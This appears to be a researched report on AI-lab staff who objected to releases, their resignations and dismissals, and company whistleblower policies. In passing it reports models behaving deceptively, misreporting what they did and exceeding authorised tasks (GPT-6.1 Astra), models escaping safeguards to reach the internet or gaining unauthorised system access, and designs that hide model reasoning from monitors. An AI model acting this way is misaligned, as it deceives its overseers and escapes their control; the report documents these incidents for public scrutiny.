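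Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of the people who warned the board. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, a hacker got into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, and Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide Slack channels. Aschenbrenner lost his job in 2024. He has said the memo was part of the reason, which OpenAI disputes.

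Security complaints relate only indirectly to release decisions, but acting on them takes engineers and time that releases also need. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. If he is right, executives may accept that a warning is accurate and still decline to act on it.

### Resignations on principle

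Outsiders have trouble telling whether an employee resigned on principle, even though her employer would have kept her, or left because her employer had made staying unpleasant or pointless. A researcher who resigns after losing her access may still say she left on principle, since that account is more dignified and may also be partly true.

Jan Leike seems to have raised his objections within OpenAI before he resigned in May 2024. He co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point, according to ABC News' *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'*. He thought the company should spend more effort preparing for the next generation of models. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny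 products" in the same week that OpenAI presented its latest model, but he directed the complaint at the company as a whole.

Sam Altman agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do" and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. Altman gave up very little by agreeing with someone who had already left, and Leike had presumably received a less satisfactory response while he still worked there. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so his career recovered almost at once. But he was a well-known researcher whom a rival was eager to hire, and few objectors are in that position.

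Two more researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI and wrote a guest essay for the New York Times objecting to the company's reported plans for advertising in ChatGPT, where users had confided their medical fears and relationship troubles. She argued that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence users in ways nobody yet understood, according to Scripps News. OpenAI had said it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue.

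Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on X. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it had become difficult to make sure the organisation's principles really guided what it did. The letter is too general for outsiders to check whether Anthropic made a bad decision. He may have kept it general deliberately, since a departing employee who criticises a specific release risks disclosing something confidential.

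Scripps doesn't say that either Hitzig or Sharma was pushed out, or report what they had told their managers beforehand. Hitzig objected to a product change, which a company can decide not to make. Sharma's objection was closer to one in the study by Widder and colleagues, where the payday lender's engineer had a concern too broad for anyone to settle.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation attracted the most attention, wasn't a safety researcher. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, believing it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face increased his worries. He raised them with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving into a safety role, but concluded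 that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race".

On September 8 he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

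Coxon's departure looks like a clear case of resigning on principle. His managers listened to him, and he was considering another job at the company rather than trying to keep the one he had. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was afraid of what it would do as the pressure increased. His warning is more credible in one way because he didn't exaggerate what he had witnessed, but he can't serve as a witness to any particular bad release.

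Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares had vested, because employees had to stay for six months to receive any. With the hypothetical $2.4 million grant used earlier, someone in his position would have gained $300,000 by waiting two more months. The real figure isn't public, and he may have kept shares from his time at OpenAI, which would have made the loss easier to bear. Leaving before the shares vested also helped him in the argument that followed, because he could say he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful.

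Coxon then testified to the New York City Council on October 5, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He told the hearing that "some kind of slowdown" in developing the most advanced models was necessary, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Slowing the entire industry is a much broader request than delaying one launch, but it fits his objection, which no single company could have satisfied.

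Two of Coxon's senior colleagues supported part of what he said without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but thought current models posed relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise advanced AI, wrote that AI developers do believe their technology could cause human extinction. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes both.

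They agreed with Coxon about the danger, but not necessarily that their employer was behaving irresponsibly. An Anthropic employee, at least a senior one, can apparently say in public that AI might kill everyone. Their remarks don't show whether he could also say that Anthropic should have held back its last model. Marks also wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies. If so, many of the most worried people also have the most standing to object, which makes it more puzzling that so few are known to have opposed a specific release. They may have objected privately, or may think their own company's models are safe enough so far.

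### A dismissal with two explanations

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, left the company involuntarily. Her team wrote rules and safeguards for the use of its products. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica for age-verified adults. Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed it. She also thought OpenAI's protections against child exploitation content were too weak, and that the company couldn't reliably keep adult material away from teenagers.

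In January 2026, OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", after she had taken a leave of absence. The company says that she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". She calls the allegation "absolutely false". Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s "Adult Mode"* takes both statements from a Wall Street Journal report.

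Either account could be true, or a mixture of the two. OpenAI might have acted on a complaint it believed, or it might have taken a doubtful complaint more seriously because she had become inconvenient. The timing fits all of these possibilities. Landymore hints that a mentorship programme she had started for women was connected to the allegation, but offers no evidence of how OpenAI reached its decision. It would help to know when the complaint arrived, who investigated it, and how the company treated other executives facing similar complaints. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of this private, including the interests of the man who complained, so outsiders may never find out.

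Like Beiermeister, an advisory council on well-being and AI had objected to ChatGPT's "adult mode" and asked OpenAI to reconsider, according to Thubron in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*. When OpenAI fired her, it still planned to launch the feature by the end of March. The council's request makes it harder to dismiss her view as eccentric, but we can learn little from it about why she lost her job.

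Her seniority is the most discouraging part of the case for more junior staff. Her team's job was to judge whether new uses of ChatGPT were acceptable, and a vice-president should have plenty of the credit that Hollander described. If OpenAI did punish her for objecting, neither her job nor her rank protected her. If it didn't, the dismissal may still have frightened her colleagues, because they had heard her objection but couldn't judge the complaint against her. OpenAI faced similar suspicions in October 2026, when it dismissed safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

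### The release that OpenAI called off

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

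OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's debut is the clearest case of safety concerns stopping a release, and no individual objector appears in it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that researchers flagged the model's behaviour during testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on the company's behalf. So the public evidence suggests that a formal test result stopped the release, rather than one person's dissent.

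For the test result to stop the release, researchers had to decide to test for deception and report the result without softening it, and someone with authority had to accept that it was bad enough. Jain said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had improved in some ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. The decision sounds close, and people probably argued on both sides. It also seems to have involved a good deal of judgement, because deception and overstepping instructions aren't among the three capability areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

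Only days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models because one of them had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. State attorneys general had been asking about the Hugging Face breach since the summer. Another incident soon after the launch would have been extremely damaging, so anyone arguing for a delay had a much better chance than the safety team had with GPT-4o in 2024. The Astra decision doesn't show that OpenAI would stop a model with the same test results in a quieter year. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI apparently decided alone, so it could also have decided to release the model.

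Objecting is much less risky for a researcher's career when she has a test to cite. She can report that the model has become more deceptive without saying that the executives are wrong, and her colleagues can repeat the test instead of asking about her motives.

Only some objections can be expressed as a failed test. The two employees who emailed executives were worried about how OpenAI ran its tests, and testing a model can't show whether anyone is watching it. Beiermeister's concern about teenagers might have become a test, with a limit on how many children could get past the age check, but someone would first have had to set that limit. Coxon's complaint about the race between companies couldn't have become a test. A lab that takes test results seriously may therefore still ignore people who think it is testing for the wrong things, and those people have to object in their own names.

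Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some evaluations that summer while it added monitoring and other protections, after disclosing that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to ETV Bharat. Pausing an evaluation can delay a model's release, but it isn't a decision to withhold the model. Both companies acted after an incident, and it is unclear whether any employee had asked for a pause beforehand.

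### Objections that leave no trace

Astra became news because OpenAI abandoned a launch it had planned for the following month. Most successful objections would be far less visible. If a researcher persuades her manager to spend two more weeks on testing, and the company hasn't announced a release date, outsiders can't tell that the model is late. Even if they could, they wouldn't know whether the cause was her objection, a software bug or a shortage of computing power. She also has little reason to publicize that she delayed her colleagues' work.

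Failed objections reach the public more easily, but mainly when events have proved the objector right. The two employees' emails were worth reporting because OpenAI's models later attacked another company. If the tests had gone smoothly, the emails would probably never have reached a reporter. This pattern makes overruled warnings look more accurate than they are. Suppose that executives overrule 100 warnings and trouble follows five of them. If reporters learn of four of those five but only one of the other 95, readers will conclude that overruled warnings are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

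Executives may still have been wrong to overrule staff who objected, because even a 5% chance of harm is a good reason to delay a launch if the harm is serious enough. But an executive who has received 100 warnings and seen 95 come to nothing will take warnings less seriously than a reader who knows only about the other five.

The press also favours prominent people. Leike and Sharma led teams, and Beiermeister was a vice-president. Coxon was more junior, but tens of millions of people read his posts. A junior tester who resigned over a launch and spent eight months looking for work would probably not appear in any newspaper. The known cases may therefore make life after leaving look easier than it usually is, while making internal objections look more hopeless than they are.

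Silence is even harder to detect, because it leaves no email that could leak. Outsiders can't distinguish a launch that the whole safety team supported from one that half of it privately opposed. Only three people described the rushed tests of GPT-4o, and they asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. If they had been slightly more afraid and said nothing, outsiders would have seen no sign that anyone on the safety team objected.

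## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026?

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at about the same time. *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026) reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They deny sharing anything confidential, and Korbak and Balesni believe they were fired for pressing safety concerns.

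### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Since late 2024, OpenAI has built models that reason in writing before they answer, on an internal scratchpad called a chain of thought. Researchers can read the scratchpad, and Korbak considers it one of the best tools for catching a misbehaving model. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, he and Balesni led a paper urging companies to preserve researchers' ability to read the scratchpad. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

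A company could lose the ability by building models that do more of their thinking without writing it down. Such models might also be more capable, so if one company built them, the others would be under pressure to follow.

In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide the scratchpad from people. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

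Balesni objected to a direction of research rather than to a release. But if companies had adopted his proposal, it would have ruled out some models long before anyone had to decide whether to release them.

### Talking to METR

OpenAI let METR investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, but staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak warned internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and still put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

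METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages after a set time.

Greenblatt was therefore both helping METR examine OpenAI's records and campaigning against a kind of design that OpenAI might have been working on. According to the researchers, OpenAI had approved conversations with him on both subjects. But an employee who has permission to discuss a subject with someone may still not be allowed to do so on Signal. She can also stray from approved subjects to an unapproved one without noticing, especially with someone who shares her worries.

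### The leak inquiry

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and made Astra less auditable (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). By then the subject was politically awkward for OpenAI as well as commercially sensitive.

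Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the source and wanted to read the researchers' Signal conversations with him. Some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on.

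A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Greenblatt denies having leaked confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, and Redwood both say they take confidentiality seriously.

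### Two accounts of the dismissals

On October 8 the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They described their work and denied being the source of the leak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to continue letting its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers. thezvi notes that they also wanted clear rules for working with outside organisations.

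OpenAI replied on X the next day. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reprints the statement in full. The company later added to the statement in comments to the Wall Street Journal and NPR. KJZZ published NPR's report as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What was the reason? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | OpenAI told Korbak it was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email |
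| Did they share secrets? | They mishandled information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside |
| Did dissent play a part? | No, and OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe it was the reason |
| What about Signal? | OpenAI hadn't approved its use, but this wasn't the sole reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
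| Did OpenAI explain itself? | It generally keeps employment matters private | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |
| Was there anything else? | There was a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter | They don't know of one, and Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with specifics |

The two accounts conflict less over secrets than they seem to. OpenAI has said publicly that the three "mishandled" information. The more specific claim, that they gave confidential information to an outside group, came from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal. An employee could mishandle information without revealing a secret, such as by discussing an approved subject in an app that leaves the company no record. So both sides might be telling the truth about what was shared, while OpenAI lets the public assume something worse.

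They may also disagree about what counts as confidential. Even if Balesni removed every technical detail from his proposal, sending it could suggest that someone was thinking of building the design he opposed. Greenblatt had already written a proposal of his own, so he would have learned less from it than most people.

OpenAI's claim of a further breach is harder to assess because, as thezvi points out, OpenAI didn't say whether it had told the researchers what the breach was. Either it told them and they left something important out of their letter, or it didn't and they can't answer the accusation.

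### Wang's email

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for work and had nearly a year earlier asked the company to remove her access, but it never did. In September she mistakenly opened a sensitive message addressed to the executive. She says she reported this immediately and told nobody what the message contained.

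An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI must therefore object to something Wang did with the access, but it hasn't said what.

The facts should be much easier to establish here than in the other two cases. OpenAI's email logs should show how many messages she opened, and its IT records should show whether she asked for her access to be removed. If she opened one message and reported it, dismissal would be a very harsh response from a company that describes itself as "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If she read the executive's email for months, most employers would dismiss her whatever her views on AI.

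Her case alone is weak evidence about whether OpenAI punishes contact with outsiders. But OpenAI dismissed her at the same hour as two colleagues whom it accused of something different. The leak inquiry may have happened to turn up two kinds of violation, or executives may have already decided to remove all three and then used whatever grounds they had for each.

### The case for secrecy

OpenAI had good reasons to take the leak seriously. A new way of designing models can be worth a great deal to a rival, and a leak can't be undone. Other companies also restrict this kind of information. When Anthropic agreed that autumn to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it told its own employees not to share model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

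Secrecy about a design can also make AI safer. If models with hidden reasoning turn out to be more powerful, news that OpenAI has built one gives every competitor a reason to build one too. Korbak and Balesni wanted to prevent a race to build such models, and a leak could have helped start one.

Disappearing messages hinder investigators even when the people who use them are innocent, because deletion destroys evidence of what they said, including evidence that would have cleared them. An employer with a serious leak may reasonably want conversations with outsiders to happen where it can check them later. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it had told employees this beforehand. It says it hadn't approved Signal, but it hasn't shown that employees knew they weren't allowed to use it, or that it enforced the rule against anyone else.

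Researchers have reasons to talk privately too. Someone who thinks her company is giving an evaluator too little access may not want to say so on the company's Slack. Safety research also depends on researchers sharing what they find. A researcher who asks an outside expert why a model's scratchpad has become harder to read has to describe the problem well enough for the expert to help, and that description may be useful to a competitor. OpenAI needed Korbak to have these conversations because he had worked on why Astra-class models had become less readable and was also METR's technical contact. Both jobs made him an obvious suspect when something about Astra leaked.

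### A breach, a pretext or some of each

If OpenAI acted only because of a breach, it would have dismissed an enthusiastic supporter of the company for the same conduct. Some public evidence fits this explanation. A leak did occur, and investigators also questioned other employees. OpenAI had previously tolerated a lot of criticism from the three researchers. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

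OpenAI's leaders were also coming to accept their arguments. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which Altman endorsed in September. In a staff memo sent before the three went public, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter. A company has little reason to dismiss people for views that its own leaders are adopting. But executives can share a researcher's opinion and still resent the pressure she puts on them. Agreement also commits a company to little. As thezvi argues, OpenAI would have endorsed these recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them.

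The researchers say that the reasons they were given were vague, that nothing was put in writing and that the dismissals came soon after an objection, all of which we would expect if the breach was a pretext. The most damaging detail comes from Balesni, who says OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Talking a lot isn't a breach of confidentiality, but leaking intellectual property would be, and he understood the remark to imply that he had done so. We also have only his version of the call.

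OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence of a pretext because a cautious legal department would also say as little as possible. The company can't easily describe a leaked design without confirming that it exists, and it may owe some privacy to the people involved. But none of these concerns would have stopped it from giving each researcher a private letter identifying the conduct at issue and the rule it allegedly broke.

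Whether it is suspicious that all three were outspoken about safety depends on whom OpenAI was investigating. Suppose that 5% of its staff are outspoken critics. If it dismissed three employees at random, the chance that all three would be critics is 1 in 8,000. But investigators looking for a leak to a safety group start with the people who talk to safety groups. If 30 employees do, and 24 of them are critics, the chance that three picked at random from those 30 would all be critics is about 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fair inquiry could easily have ended with three critics being dismissed.

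OpenAI may also have found real but minor violations and punished them more harshly because the three had become tiresome. Or its leaders may have sincerely but wrongly believed that the three were behind the leak. The company said it had lost "trust", and an executive's trust in someone depends partly on how often they have argued. Milliken and colleagues described how coworkers come to read everything a "troublemaker" does in the worst light. Someone who would normally consider a Signal chat with disappearing messages good security could see it as concealment when a critic uses one.

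Some mixture of this kind seems the most plausible explanation. It accounts for both the real leak inquiry and OpenAI's failure to identify a violation that would obviously justify dismissal. But the evidence for it isn't strong, and one well-documented disclosure of a secret would vindicate OpenAI on Korbak and Balesni.

### Who could find out

As in Margaret Mitchell's case at Google, the most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who did the same things but hadn't criticised it. If other staff used Signal with outside researchers and got only a warning, the case that the dismissals were retaliatory becomes much stronger. It would also help to know which written policies applied, exactly what OpenAI had authorised Balesni to discuss, and whether executives talked about removing the three before investigators saw their phones. OpenAI holds nearly all of this information.

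Identifying the person who spoke to The Information wouldn't settle why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. If the source was someone else, the three would be innocent of the leak, but OpenAI says they also broke other rules.

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas put some of these questions to Altman on October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested a response by November 13, but it is unclear whether OpenAI answered.

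The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside group. Though sympathetic, the lawmakers partly accepted OpenAI's version, since the researchers say they shared nothing confidential. The description also makes the case sound more like a deliberate disclosure than a dispute over ordinary work.

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A state with subpoena power may be able to change that, but slowly. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over how it tests its models, blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than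 public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The suit could bring out internal messages that bear on how executives saw their critics, though that isn't its purpose.

None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI over the dismissals. Such a lawsuit would address OpenAI's reasons more directly, because the company would have to defend them under oath.

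### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over information before. In April 2024, after an internal investigation, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of the Superalignment team for alleged leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. It wasn't clear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later gave his own version, which thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*. He says human resources gave him an official warning for sharing his memo about Chinese espionage with board members, and told him that the worry was racist and unconstructive. In interviews before his dismissal, OpenAI asked him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman in November 2023.

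The leak OpenAI cited was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier. But by his account in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him, "because of the security memo". If so, he had committed a minor violation but lost his job for going to the board. OpenAI disputes that the memo was part of the reason.

Executives may have wanted Aschenbrenner gone because of the dispute over Altman's removal, rather than because he had warned about security. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman. He also appears not to have signed the letter in which 95% of staff demanded Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

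His case most resembles Balesni's. Both men took a concern to a board member, shared a document with an outside researcher, and lost their jobs over how they handled information. This pattern makes it somewhat more likely that the 2026 dismissals were retaliation. But a company that punished leaks strictly and fairly would also keep dismissing safety researchers, because they share documents with outsiders more than most employees do.

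The main difference is how much OpenAI told the people it dismissed. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the decisive reason plainly, and that OpenAI looked bad when he repeated it in public. thezvi suggests that this experience may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals. If companies learn from such cases to say less, retaliation will be harder for objectors to prove and for employers to disprove.

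### Guessing where the line is

Even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's silence about the reasons could discourage dissent. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job for sending a design to a friend can avoid doing that. If she doesn't know the reason, she has to consider everything he did, which included criticising the company, lobbying a board member, arguing for giving METR more access and using Signal. Her safest course is to do none of these things, although most of them are useful to the company.

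This can happen even if she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth. Suppose that before the dismissals she put her chance of being penalized for objecting at 2%, and that she thinks it would be 10% if the company does punish critics. If she now believes OpenAI's account with 70% confidence, her estimate rises to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%. With the $1.5 million loss and one in twenty chance of success from the earlier example, she must value changing the decision at $1.32 million, up from $600,000, for objecting to be worthwhile.

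Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the message to remaining employees was that they "could be next, without being told why". Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the dismissals would discourage any employee who disagreed from speaking up. All three have left the company, two of them in a dispute with it. Current employees have said almost nothing in public. They might be afraid, or have been told not to comment, or believe that OpenAI was right.

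The fear also affects outside evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them which records to ask for and what the records mean. An employee who worries that a friendly explanation could later look like a leak will answer only what she is asked, so an evaluator can learn little even with a desk in the building.

OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the three researchers. It could tell employees which outside groups they may talk to, on what subjects and through which apps, and whether a first mistake leads to a warning or dismissal. Korbak and his colleagues asked for such rules. OpenAI agreed with their recommendations in general terms, but it doesn't appear to have published any rules of this kind.

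## What do AI companies promise staff who object?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing savings that can make dissent easier, because OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who resigned that spring, declined to sign. He risked losing shares worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the whistleblower-support group AIWI.

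Companies often offer departing employees extra severance in exchange for their silence. OpenAI instead used pay that people had already earned, so their silence cost it nothing. The agreement also made resignation a weaker form of protest, because a researcher who resigned over a release and signed couldn't criticise the decision to release.

According to a post on the forum LessWrong cited by AIWI, more than 500 former OpenAI employees were under a lifelong ban on criticising the company, and only five were publicly confirmed as released from it. That count is a poor guide to how many people OpenAI released, because someone who regains the right to criticise the company has no particular reason to announce it.

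OpenAI reversed itself once the terms became public. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then told former employees it wouldn't enforce their non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had made the promise. OpenAI may well never have cancelled any shares, but that could be because the threat worked, since a company doesn't need to carry out a threat like this if people sign and stay quiet.

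In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied ever trying to block such reports, and that October it became the first big AI lab to publish its policy on raising concerns.

OpenAI has kept some non-disparagement agreements, but only where it and an individual have agreed not to criticise each other, according to its survey response for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies in the index. OpenAI's confidentiality clauses can also limit what people disclose publicly, but not what they tell the company or a regulator. Mutual non-disparagement agreements are common when two sides settle a dispute, so the people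 with the most serious complaints may be the most likely to sign one.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn about advanced AI. The signatories included William Saunders and Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI, and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind.

They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements or threats to vested pay to prevent criticism about risks. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes their call for a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked for a culture in which staff could criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets.

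Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against someone who makes confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. It is hard to settle who should decide that those channels have failed. Leaving it to the company would give employees little protection, but leaving it to the employee would mean that one person with poor judgement could, in good faith, publish a design that took years to develop.

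### OpenAI's policy

On January 12, 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced its original three-page policy with a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company, and it separates misconduct from AI safety concerns.

Misconduct means breaking a law or an OpenAI policy, or endangering people's health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include failing to follow the Preparedness Framework, gaps in launch processes and new risks from a model's capabilities.

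OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, Compliance, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line, a service for anonymous reports. The company prefers that they raise safety concerns in the ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context, but staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

OpenAI says it can't see the data that would identify an anonymous reporter, though it can exchange messages with the reporter through the service. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted anonymity that employees could verify, but employees have to take this promise on trust, and they have some reason for caution. AIWI lists a press account from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT to search Slack and email for employees who had seen leaked information. Nobody has suggested that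 OpenAI uses the tool on Integrity Line reports, but the same method would work on them.

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and subtler treatment such as a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. An objector whose manager stops inviting her to meetings as punishment would therefore have grounds for a complaint. But OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If a manager sincerely comes to see an objector as difficult, as Milliken and colleagues described, his poor review of her would count as honest feedback.

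OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct, including retaliation, within two business days and give an update within 30. An investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal, establishes the facts and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Thirty to 45 days after a retaliation case closes, OpenAI may check on the person who complained. The next promotion round could easily come after that check, and the Future of Life Institute recommends at least 12 months of monitoring.

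OpenAI also lists using unauthorised communication channels as misconduct, so staff had at least general notice of such a rule before the company cited Signal in the October dismissals.

### If the release is lawful but seems unwise

The Raising Concerns Policy covers a researcher who thinks OpenAI followed its procedure but still made a bad decision. She only has to reasonably believe that a safety concern needs more attention, and doesn't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. The policy formally bars OpenAI from punishing her for raising the concern.

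OpenAI promises much less about how it will handle a safety objection than about how it will treat the researcher who raises it. When someone escalates a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the right people have already decided, and close the matter. OpenAI says this review isn't a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in its procedure for misconduct, so a researcher who objects ten days before a launch has no promised date for an answer.

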